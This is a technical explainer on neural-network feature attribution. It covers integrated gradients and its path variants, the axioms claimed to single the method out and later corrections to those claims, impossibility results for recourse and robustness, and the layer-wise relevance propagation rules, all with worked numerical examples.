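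Two inputs to a linear model can produce the same output through different features, so Salek and Enguehard's argument that all points on a plateau should receive similar scores is too strong as a general rule. But in their network, the large scores came from the shape of the function along the straight-line path, and a slightly different path would have avoided them.

### Inputs where the scores jump

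A small change in the input can also change the scores abruptly. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves this with the function |y1 − y2| and the baseline (0, 0). The inputs (1, 1 + ε/2) and (1, 1 − ε/2) lie on either side of the diagonal, and both have the output ε/2. On the line from the baseline to the first input, y2 is larger than y1, so the gradient is (−1, 1) and y1 scores −1. On the line to the second, y1 is larger, so the gradient is (1, −1) and y1 scores +1. The inputs are ε apart, which can be as small as we like, but their scores for y1 always differ by 2.

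The jump occurs because the whole line, starting at the baseline, lies on the kink. When the line only crosses a kink, as in the two-input example, a small shift of the input moves the crossing point slightly and the scores change smoothly.

Lundstrom and colleagues also prove a bound on how quickly a feature's score can change when the model is smooth. If the derivative with respect to feature i is never larger than M, the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and feature i ranges over an interval of width d, then the feature's score changes by at most M + Ld/2 per unit of change in the input. M bounds the effect of the change in the factor x_i − x'_i, and Ld/2 bounds the effect of the change in the average gradient. The factor of one half arises because the lines to two nearby inputs start at the same baseline and separate gradually. The bound does not apply to ReLU networks,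 which have no finite L.

People can exploit this sensitivity. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) slightly altered photographs of flowers, using a known attack that changes the heatmap but not the prediction. For one photograph, only one of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. They then trained networks with an extra penalty on how much the attributions can change near each training example. For the same photograph, two of these networks kept about 600 of the top 1,000 pixels. This remedy changes the model rather than the attribution method, so it doesn't help explain a network that is already in use.

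### Noisy copies, guided paths and blur

SmoothGrad averages over randomly perturbed copies of the input. It can be combined with integrated gradients by computing the scores for every copy and averaging them. The averaged scores add up to the average output for the noisy copies minus the baseline output, so they no longer exactly match the difference for the original input. Each copy needs a gradient at every step, so a single heatmap takes 10,000 gradients with 50 copies and 200 steps, settings that *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* uses in its experiments.

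Guided integrated gradients, a method by Kapishnikov and colleagues, changes the path. At each step, the algorithm moves only the pixels with the smallest derivatives, for instance the lowest tenth, towards their final values. Pixels with large derivatives move later, when their derivatives may have shrunk. Because each step depends on the gradient at the previous one, software cannot compute the steps for one image in parallel. The path can also go far from the straight line, through inputs unlike any real image. To limit this, the method divides the line into segments and makes the path return to it at fixed anchor points.

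Blur integrated gradients start from a heavily blurred version of the photograph and remove the blur gradually. This avoids using a black image as the baseline, and the intermediate images contain no sharp detail that the original lacks.

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared these methods by how well the heatmaps matched regions that people had marked. Each number below is the probability that a random pixel inside the marked region scores higher than a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is what chance would give. The ImageNet column is for one network, Inception, on about 4,000 everyday photographs, and the other column is for 165 retinal images.

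| Method | ImageNet | Retinal images |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector, which ignores the model | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Blur path | 0.662 | 0.830 |
| Guided path | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided path with 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.773 | 0.637 |

On everyday photographs, plain integrated gradients barely beat an edge detector, and smoothing helped most. On the retinal images, smoothing removed the method's advantage over the edge detector, probably because the lesions are small and averaging spreads out the scores. The guided path also failed on these images until anchors kept it near the straight line.

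The guided path's advantage also depends on the test. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compared the methods on six newer networks, and the guided path did worse than the straight line on all six in two tests. The first test deletes the highest-scoring pixels first, and the network's confidence fell more slowly with the guided path. The second restores pixels to a blurred image and tracks accuracy.

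### Newer paths and weights

Salek and Enguehard look for the shortest path, defining a path's length as the total amount the output rises and falls along it. Steep regions therefore add more length than flat ones. For models with few inputs, they build a graph by connecting sampled points to their nearest neighbours, then run a standard shortest-path algorithm on it. Images have too many dimensions for this, so they start from the straight line and adjust it to avoid large gradients without moving too far away. They report better results than integrated gradients on photographs in two tests that mask the highest-scoring pixels.

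Their theoretical argument is weaker. They propose that scores should not cancel, meaning that the absolute values of the scores should add up to the absolute change in output, and state a theorem that a path method achieves this exactly when it uses a shortest path. The linear function x1 − x2 is a counterexample. Its gradient is constant, so every path from (0, 0) to (3, 1) gives the scores 3 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 4, but the output rises by only 2. The straight line is a shortest path here, because the output rises steadily along it. Scores should be allowed to cancel, because some features do count against a prediction.

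*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a path that adds the coarse structure of an image before its fine detail. Singular value decomposition writes the difference between image and baseline as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. The path introduces the strong patterns first, with some overlap so that none appears abruptly. With complete overlap, the path is the straight line. This ordering is meant to keep fine texture, to which networks are very sensitive, out of the early steps. Since the path depends only on the image and the baseline, the method needs one extra decomposition per image and no search. Kim and colleagues report less noise than with earlier path methods, but acknowledge that their argument for the path does not show that the scores are more faithful to the model.

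Other proposals keep the straight line but weight its steps differently. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores over baselines drawn at random from the line. The paper proves that this is equivalent to weighting each gradient by the probability that the random baseline lies before it. With uniform sampling, the weight is α, and the variance due to independent gradient noise falls to a third.

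But the weights also shrink the signal. In a linear model they halve every score but reduce the noise only to 58 per cent of its former size, so the noise grows relative to the scores. The weights are also smallest near the baseline, where GoogleNet's output changed most. In the two-input example the method gives scores of (1.125, −0.375), which add up to 0.75 rather than the output of 1.

Entropy-regularized integrated gradients divide the change in output at each step among the features in proportion to exp(g_i²/τ), where g_i is the derivative for feature i. Setting τ high makes the shares nearly equal, which reduces the noise. The paper reports that the attributions were on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method, but the average lead in tests that delete or restore pixels was only 0.44 per cent.

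The two-input example shows a drawback of this stability. The derivatives are 1 and −1, and their squares are equal, so each feature receives half of every increase and the scores are (0.5, 0.5) for any τ. x2 therefore gets a positive score, although raising it from 0 to 1 can only lower the output. A feature that the network ignores would also receive a share, since its derivative is 0 and exp(0) = 1.

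### Networks that need only one gradient

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, remove the biases from a ReLU network so that one backward pass gives exact integrated gradients for a zero baseline. Without biases, the network's output scales with its input, so the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to the input. The average gradient along the line is therefore the gradient at the input, and integrated gradients equal gradient × input.

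Removing the biases reduces accuracy only slightly. Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers with and without biases, and measured how often the correct class was among the top five guesses. This top-five accuracy fell from 79.2 to 78.5 per cent for AlexNet, from 90.4 to 90.3 for VGG-16 and from 92.6 to 91.1 for ResNet-50. They also compared gradient × input with integrated gradients computed in many steps. In the ordinary networks the two differed by 79 to 98 per cent on average, and in the networks without biases by at most 1.2 per cent.

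The saving matters most when developers use attributions during training, for example to penalise a model for relying on the wrong features, because they need new attributions at every step. Based on Hesse and colleagues' measurements, training ResNet-50 with a 32-sample approximation of the integral would take about 130 times as long as with the single gradient.

The shortcut works only for the zero baseline, and a network without biases must output zero when its input is zero. It also doesn't help with noise or jumps. Every kink in such a network extends in a straight line from the origin, so the path from a zero baseline never crosses one, and averaging the gradients along it has no smoothing effect. When the input moves across a kink, the gradient jumps and the scores can jump with it. This happens for |y1 − y2|, which is a ReLU network without biases.

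## The axioms of integrated gradients and whether they single it out

All path methods conserve the output, yet three paths through the two-input network gave three different sets of scores, so the choice of the straight line needs another justification. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for one in axioms, properties they thought every attribution method should have, because they did not trust experiments to settle the matter. If deleting the highest-scoring pixels makes a prediction collapse, the heatmap may be right, or the network may never have seen a picture damaged in that way. If a heatmap highlights the leaves around a butterfly, either the attribution is wrong or the network really uses the leaves. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that integrated gradients are the only path method that satisfies all their axioms. This was wrong as stated, but later work repaired it by adding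 further axioms.

### Six axioms

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero. | For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the input 2 has a non-zero score against the baseline 0. |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | If the function does not depend on a feature, that feature's score is zero. | In f(x1, x2) = x1², the score of x2 is 0. |
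| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input have the same attributions. | ReLU(2x) and 2·ReLU(x) give x the same score. |
| Linearity | The scores for a·f + b·g are a times the scores for f plus b times the scores for g. | If a model averages two networks, its scores are the averages of theirs. |
| Conservation | The scores add up to f(x) − f(x'). | In the two-input network, 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. |
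| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, their scores are equal. | For a sigmoid of x1 + x2 at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both features score the same. |

Most of these axioms follow from the formula for integrated gradients. Implementation invariance holds because the formula uses only the gradients of f, which depend on the function and not on the weights that implement it. The scores are linear in f because derivatives and integrals are linear. If f does not depend on a feature, the derivative with respect to that feature is zero along the whole line, so the feature's score is zero. If f is symmetric in two features that have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input, the two features stay equal along the straight line, so f has the same derivative with respect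 to both and their scores are equal.

Sensitivity (a) follows from conservation and the factor x_i − x'_i. When the input differs from the baseline in only one feature, that factor makes every other feature's attribution zero, so the one that differs receives the whole difference in output.

Implementation invariance matters because training from different random starting points can produce different weights for the same function, and an explanation shouldn't depend on which weights training happened to produce. Sundararajan and colleagues use this axiom to argue against backward-propagation methods.

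Conservation needs a slightly stronger condition than the one in the 2017 paper. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point to Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Integrating that derivative gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove conservation for functions whose steepness has an upper limit and which have a gradient at almost every point of the path. The steepness of a ReLU network always has an upper limit, and the network has a gradient at almost every point of the path unless the path runs along a kink.

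### The argument from cost sharing

Economists already knew integrated gradients as a way to share costs. In a cost-sharing problem, several participants each demand some amount of a service, a function gives the total cost, and a method divides that cost among them. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a method that increases all demands from zero in proportion and charges each participant, for each unit demanded, the average marginal cost along the way. If the demands are treated as features, this is the formula for integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

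Suppose two departments use a machine for 3 hours and 1 hour, and the total cost is the cube of the total hours, or 4³ = 64. When both departments have used a fraction α of their hours, the marginal cost of machine time is 3·(4α)² = 48α² per hour. The average of this marginal cost over α from 0 to 1 is 16 per hour, so the departments pay 48 and 16.

Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004) proved that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues took this to mean that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and conservation. They then argued that the only path method that preserves symmetry is the one that uses a straight line.

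The function x1·x2 illustrates the symmetry step. On a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score of x1 is the area under the path and the score of x2 is the area above it. The two areas are equal for the diagonal, but they can also be equal for a path that weaves across it. To rule out a weaving path, the proof takes a stretch where the path stays on one side of the diagonal and builds a symmetric function that changes only on that stretch, which makes the two scores differ.

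### Paths that turn back

Lundstrom and colleagues showed that Friedman's theorem does not apply to neural networks. The theorem assumes that zero demand costs nothing, that the cost function is continuously differentiable, that the cost never falls when a demand rises, and that nobody's share is negative. These assumptions are natural for costs, but a network's output can fall when a feature rises, and conservation then requires negative scores.

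Without the ban on negative shares, a path can turn back. For f = x1·x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), a path can go up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). x1 gains a score of 1 on the way across and x2 gains −1 on the way down, so the result is (1, −1). Neither a monotone path, on which no feature reverses direction, nor an average of such paths can give a negative score here, because the derivatives and the movements of the features are never negative. Yet the path that turns back satisfies all four axioms in the claim, so the claim is false. Friedman's theorem concerns only monotone paths.

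A path that takes detours can produce meaningless scores. On the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each clockwise lap around the unit square adds 1 to the score of x1 and subtracts 1 from the score of x2. After 100 laps and a final run along the diagonal, the scores are 100.5 and −99.5, even though the output is only 1.

The path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) through (0, 1) and (1, 1) also breaks sensitivity (a). The function x1·(1 − x2) rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 0), and only x1 differs between these two points. But x1 changes while x2 is 1, where x1 has no effect, so x2 gets the whole score. Conservation therefore implies sensitivity (a) for monotone paths but not for paths in general. Adding sensitivity (a) as a separate axiom would not exclude the laps, because they stay inside the box that has the baseline and the input as opposite corners. When only one feature differs, that box is a line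 along which only that feature can change.

Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap in two uniqueness claims from 2020, one in the paper that introduced blur integrated gradients and one in a paper by Sundararajan and Amir Najmi. They did not settle whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average over paths, if paths are allowed to turn back.

### Non-decreasing positivity and the Shapley value

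Their repair is an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores when the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. The reasoning is that a feature cannot have lowered the output if moving it towards its final value never does. The detour violates this axiom, since x1·x2 never falls as the features rise from zero.

With this addition, the methods that satisfy linearity, conservation and sensitivity (b) are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The proof turns the network into a cost function. It first shifts and reflects the coordinates so that the baseline is zero and no input feature is negative. The output may still fall in places, but its slopes are bounded, so adding a steep enough linear function c·x makes the sum non-decreasing. For the two-input network, adding x2 is enough, because the output never falls faster than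 x2 rises. Friedman's theorem applies to the sum, and by linearity we can then subtract the scores of c·x. The proof covers continuously differentiable models, and Lundstrom and colleagues extend it to ReLU networks as long as almost none of the paths run along a kink.

The Shapley value with fixed replacement values is an average over paths, since each order of adding the features gives a path that changes one feature at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley value satisfies all six axioms in the table.

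Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can give different scores. One example is f = min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, x1 is smaller than x2 at every point after the baseline, so the gradient is (1, 0) and integrated gradients give the scores (1, 0). Changing either feature alone from its baseline value to its input value leaves the output at 0, and changing both raises it to 1, so the Shapley value of each feature is 0.5.

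Both answers are defensible. x1 is the bottleneck, and a small change in x2 would make no difference. But resetting x2 to zero would remove the whole output, so x2 is just as necessary as x1. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective". Integrated gradients are less stable than the Shapley value here. If x2 drops from 3 to 0.99, the integrated gradients scores become (0, 0.99), because all the credit moves from x1 to x2 when x2 falls below 1. The Shapley value changes only from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.495, 0.495).

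Their stronger argument against the Shapley value is the amount of computation it requires. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, adding the pixels in a single order takes about 10,000 runs of the network, far more than integrated gradients needs in total.

### Symmetric paths that are not straight

The symmetry axiom does not uniquely determine the straight line, even among methods that use a single monotone path. Lerma and Lucas noticed that the axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. A method can therefore satisfy it by following the straight line in those cases and any other path otherwise.

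Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a compact example. As t goes from 0 to 1, feature i has the value

x'_i + (x_i − x'_i) · t^((x_i − x'_i)²)

Symmetry holds because features that change by the same amount move together, but features that change by different amounts move separately. In the two-input network, x1 follows 3t⁹ and x2 follows t between (0, 0) and (3, 1). The path enters the active region at about (1.95, 0.95), and the scores are about (1.05, −0.05) instead of (1.5, −0.5).

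Lerma and Lucas call their own example artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line without a justification. Some newer methods have one. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that a path gives symmetric features equal scores whenever it keeps their values equal at every point, and they use this to defend their guided path. Salek and Enguehard note that path methods satisfy conservation, sensitivity and implementation invariance, and that only symmetry may fail. But linearity may also fail when the path depends on the model, because f, g and f + g may each get a different path.

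New methods are still checked axiom by axiom. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) introduces a path method that accounts for dependencies among the features. It proves that the method satisfies every axiom on its list except one, which the method fails. Some of the proofs need extra assumptions about the structure of the dependencies.

### Four sets of axioms that leave one method

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that integrated gradients are the only method satisfying each of the following sets of axioms.

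| Methods under comparison | Axioms |
|---|---|
| Monotone path methods | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, conservation, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline, for analytic models | Linearity, conservation, sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, for analytic models | A fixed rule for products of powers, continuity of Taylor approximations |

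An analytic model equals its Taylor series around every point, so ReLU networks are not analytic. For ReLU networks, the third set needs either non-decreasing positivity as an additional axiom or a version of symmetric monotonicity that allows for kinks.

Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units does not change its score. If a model that takes temperature in Fahrenheit is adapted to take Celsius, a given temperature should keep its score. Together with symmetry, this axiom forces a path method to use a straight line. One can shift and stretch the features so that each one that differs from its baseline goes from 0 to 1. These features then all share the same baseline value and the same input value, so symmetry applies to every pair of them and forces the path onto the diagonal. Undoing the shifting and stretching turns the diagonal into the straight line between the original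 baseline and input. The Shapley value also satisfies both axioms, and the theorem excludes it only because it averages many paths.

Proportionality applies to functions that depend only on the sum of the features, and it requires the scores to be proportional to the feature values when the baseline is zero. In the machine example, both departments pay 16 an hour under Aumann and Shapley's method. Under the Shapley value, they pay 45 and 19 in total, or 15 and 19 an hour. Charging both the same hourly rate seems fair, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

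Symmetric monotonicity constrains a feature's score per unit, which is its score divided by its change from the baseline. If the slope of f with respect to x_i is nowhere greater than the slope of g with respect to x_j, then x_i's score per unit in f must not be higher than x_j's in g. A feature that has not changed from the baseline scores zero.

This axiom can determine a score exactly. For example, f = x1·x2² and g = x2³/3 can be compared at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The slope of f with respect to x1 equals the slope of g with respect to x2, since both are x2². g depends only on x2, so x2 receives its whole output of 1/3. The axiom requires equal scores per unit for equal slopes, so x1 must also receive 1/3 in f. The output of f is 1, so x2 receives the remaining 2/3 by conservation. Integrated gradients give the same scores, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. The full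 proof treats all products of powers this way, then uses polynomials to approximate the slopes of any other analytic function.

The last set of axioms starts from products in which each feature's change from the baseline is raised to some power. The features share the output in proportion to their powers, so for (x1 − x1')¹⁰⁰ · (x2 − x2'), x1 receives 100/101 of the output and x2 receives 1/101. A continuity axiom then requires the scores for a function's Taylor polynomials to approach the scores for the function itself. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the Shapley value's equal split naive for this product. But the product is zero if either factor is zero, so anyone who considers x2 as necessary as x1 in min(x1, x2) can say the same here.

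ReLU networks have no Taylor series at their kinks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that can approximate it as closely as one likes. They show that the scores of the smoothed networks approach those of the original if the line from baseline to input avoids the kinks almost everywhere. Economists have a similar result for costs. *Cost sharing* extends Aumann and Shapley's prices to piecewise linear cost functions, which can also have kinks, and proves that they are still the only prices satisfying a set of five axioms.

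Integrated gradients is therefore unique only if one accepts axioms that are easier to reject than the original six, or compares it only with other single-path methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that a single best attribution method exists, since no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property. They recommend integrated gradients where the additional axioms suit the application. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that which of two attributions is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers.

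### What a score does not reveal about the model

People often take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score near zero to mean that the feature has no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The paper proves that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

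A single feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and consider two small networks:

- f(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x)
- g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

The functions f and g both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so conservation gives the feature a score of 1 in each. But at x = 2, f has slope 0.5 and g has slope −1, so a user cannot tell from the score whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output.

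The theorem generalises this to any question about how the output behaves when one feature moves within some distance of its current value. A user looks at the scores and decides between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. The theorem covers any method that satisfies conservation and a form of linearity, which requires that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both qualify. With any such method, the detection rate that the user can guarantee is never higher than the worst-case rate of false alarms, so the user can guarantee no better performance than a coin toss.

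The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough. As in the example, whatever the model does near the input, one can adjust the function elsewhere until the score takes any chosen value. The plain gradient doesn't have this problem, and it correctly gives the effect of sufficiently small changes to the input.

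Integrated gradients meet the theorem's two requirements, and the theorem is about what users cannot infer as a result. Sarpong and Commey are therefore not quite right to summarise it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that the methods work on typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For the models a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the score at x = 1 disagrees with the slope in between a quarter and a half of cases, for a certain range of baselines. They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested how well the methods predict whether raising or lowering a feature would give a higher output, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP, the standard software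 for Shapley values, did about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

On images, every method performed close to random guessing. This is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it seems, because the experiment tested single pixels and people read heatmaps by region. The tabular results are more serious because people use scores to decide which single feature to change.

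Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. For example, one can check whether a watermark affects a prediction by varying the watermark's pixels at random and observing the output. For ten pixels and a model whose steepness is at most 1, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the approach suits questions about a few features better than questions about whole images.

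### Recourse and robustness

Someone whom a model has turned down may want recourse, meaning advice on what to change. People also want explanations to be robust, so that similar applicants receive similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can provide both. In their definition, a method provides recourse if its scores, read as a direction, point towards a change within the person's reach that improves the output enough. A method is robust if its scores change continuously with the input.

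The function x² shows the conflict. Suppose a person can move x by at most 1 and needs to raise the output by 0.5. Moving right works from any x ≥ −0.25, and moving left works from any x ≤ 0.25. The score must therefore be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though either direction would work.

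Fokkema and colleagues found the same problem with a simple profile picture check that accepts a photograph if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness. For one rejected picture, all the methods they tried produced a flat heatmap, although darkening the background would have been enough to get it accepted.

They also construct a counterexample for integrated gradients, with f(x) = exp(−x²) and the baseline 0. The score is f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. Someone far to the right who wants a lower output has to move further right, but the negative score points left. The counterexample depends partly on how the score is read. The score describes the effect of moving from the baseline to x, and dividing it by x gives the average slope, which correctly indicates that moving further right lowers the output. At x = 0 this reading doesn't help, because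 the slope is zero and moving in either direction lowers the output.

Integrated gradients gives continuous scores for smooth models, but in ReLU networks the scores can jump, as they do for |y1 − y2|. The method can therefore lack both continuity and recourse, whereas Fokkema and colleagues treat it as always continuous and so able to lack only recourse.

The conflict disappears when the acceptable inputs form a convex set, because there is then exactly one nearest acceptable input and the direction towards it changes continuously. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but few others do. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that an explanation could instead list several directions that would work, so that it need not switch abruptly between them. Where a method must give a single direction, they would prioritise recourse over robustness.

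## Layer-wise relevance propagation: passing the output back through the layers

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. The method divides the network's output among the input features. It works backward from the output layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, until it reaches the input. LRP needs only the neuron values that the network computes for the original input, whereas integrated gradients evaluate the network at many artificial inputs between the baseline and the input.

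### Dividing the relevance of one neuron

Suppose neuron k receives the activations a_j of the neurons in the layer below through the weights w_jk, and has the bias b_k. It computes

z_k = Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k and a_k = ReLU(z_k)

The product a_j w_jk is the contribution of neuron j to neuron k. LRP first sets the relevance of the output neuron to f(x) and then works downwards. If neuron k has relevance R_k, neuron j receives a part in proportion to its contribution:

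R_(j←k) = (a_j w_jk / z_k) · R_k

A neuron usually feeds several others, so its relevance is the sum of the parts it receives:

R_j = Σ_k R_(j←k)

These two steps repeat at every layer, and the relevances of the input features are the attribution.

In a classifier, the starting value is usually the score of the predicted class before the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Starting from another class's score shows the evidence for and against that class. Bach and colleagues took an image of a handwritten 2 and explained the network's score for the digit 6, which was negative. The lower part of the 2 resembles a 6 and received positive relevance, but it was outweighed by the negative relevance of the arc at the top, which a 6 does not have.

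To prove conservation, assume that the parts leaving each neuron add up to its relevance, so that Σ_j R_(j←k) = R_k. Changing the order of summation gives

Σ_j R_j = Σ_j Σ_k R_(j←k) = Σ_k Σ_j R_(j←k) = Σ_k R_k

Neighbouring layers therefore have the same total relevance. The total at the output layer is f(x), so the scores of the input features add up to f(x).

The proof works for any way of dividing R_k into parts that sum to R_k, so Bach and colleagues define LRP by conditions on the sums and allow many formulas for the division. LRP doesn't require the network to be differentiable or the user to choose a baseline.

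The assumption fails when neuron k has a nonzero bias b_k, because the contributions of the neurons below then add up to z_k − b_k. Together those neurons receive R_k · (1 − b_k/z_k), and the bias absorbs the remaining R_k · b_k/z_k. If b_k and z_k have opposite signs, the bias takes a negative share and the neurons below receive more than R_k.

In the two-input example, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) at (3, 1), the outer neuron receives 3 and −1 from the inner ReLUs and −1 from its bias, so z = 1. Its relevance, also 1, splits into 3, −1 and −1. Each inner ReLU has one input and no bias, so that input receives all of its relevance. The scores are therefore 3 for x1 and −1 for x2, with −1 left on the bias.

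Bach and colleagues suggest that one can spread the bias's share over the neurons below. Splitting it equally would give scores of (2.5, −1.5). Letzgus and colleagues mention another option, which is to leave the bias out of the denominator. The denominator is then 2, and the scores are (1.5, −0.5). Both pairs of scores add up to the output. The rules below keep the bias in the denominator, as an extra neuron with activation 1.

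### LRP-0, LRP-ε, LRP-γ and the αβ rule

LRP-0 is the proportional formula above, which treats positive and negative contributions alike. When they nearly cancel, z_k is small and the shares can be far larger than the relevance being divided. For example, the two-input network outputs 0.01 at the input (3, 1.99), but LRP-0 gives the scores 3 and −1.99.

LRP-ε adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

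R_j = Σ_k [ a_j w_jk / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) ] · R_k

The stabilizer ε prevents division by zero and absorbs the fraction ε/(|z_k| + ε) of the neuron's relevance. With ε = 0.25 at the outer neuron, it absorbs a fifth of the relevance at (3, 1), where z = 1. At (3, 1.99) it absorbs 96 per cent, and the scores shrink to about 0.12 and −0.08. LRP-ε therefore mainly removes relevance from neurons whose inputs are weak or largely cancel, which makes heatmaps sparser. However, the scores no longer sum to the output, even in a network without biases.

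LRP-γ favours positive contributions by enlarging the positive weights. With w⁺ = max(0, w), the rule is

R_j = Σ_k [ a_j (w_jk + γ w_jk⁺) / Σ_j a_j (w_jk + γ w_jk⁺) ] · R_k

In the two-input example with γ = 1, the contribution of x1 doubles to 6, while x2 and the bias still contribute −1 each. The denominator is 4, so x1 scores 1.5, and x2 and the bias score −0.25 each. As γ grows, x1 dominates the sum, and the scores of x1 and x2 approach 1 and 0.

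The αβ rule divides positive and negative contributions separately:

R_j = Σ_k [ α · (a_j w_jk)⁺ / Σ_j (a_j w_jk)⁺ − β · (a_j w_jk)⁻ / Σ_j (a_j w_jk)⁻ ] · R_k

The superscripts select the positive and negative parts, and α − β = 1. Positive contributions together receive α times the relevance, and negative ones together receive −β times. With α = 1 and β = 0, the negative contributions receive nothing, and the rule is the limit of LRP-γ as γ goes to infinity.

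The original paper puts a plus sign before β and requires α + β = 1. Its example sets both to 1/2, which gives x2 a score of +0.25 even though x2 lowers the output. In that notation, β has to be negative for an input that lowers the output to get a negative score.

The table compares the rules when they are applied to the outer neuron at (3, 1) and each inner ReLU passes its relevance on unchanged.

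| Rule | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Bias | Stabilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 | 2.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, the rule preserves the total only if a neuron has a negative contribution as well as positive ones. An inner ReLU here has only a positive contribution, so the rule would double its relevance, and software has to make an exception for such neurons. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 avoids this problem, because every active ReLU neuron has at least one positive contribution, if only from its bias.

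Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early image network, but that α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. A likely reason is that with α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with relevance 1 passes down 2 in positive and 1 in negative relevance, so the total size of the scores can triple at every layer, whereas with β = 0 it cannot grow.

### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

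The scores (3, −1) are also what gradient × input gives for this network. The two methods agree in every ReLU network, and the proof shows by induction that each neuron satisfies

R_k = a_k · ∂f/∂a_k

At the output neuron, a_k is f itself and the derivative is 1, so the formula gives R = f. Now suppose that it holds for all neurons in one layer. Substituting it into LRP-0 gives, for a neuron j in the layer below,

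R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / z_k) · a_k · ∂f/∂a_k = a_j · Σ_k w_jk · (a_k / z_k) · ∂f/∂a_k

For a ReLU, a_k/z_k is 1 when z_k is positive and 0 when z_k is negative. These are also the slopes of the ReLU, so the last sum is the chain rule for ∂f/∂a_j. The formula therefore holds for neuron j too, and at the input it becomes R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

The proof depends on keeping the bias in the denominator, since otherwise a_k/z_k would not equal the slope. It also shows that the biases account for the part of the output missing from gradient × input. Like gradient × input, LRP-0 suffers from the noise of shattered gradients and gives the saturated neuron 1 − ReLU(1 − x) a score of zero at x = 2.

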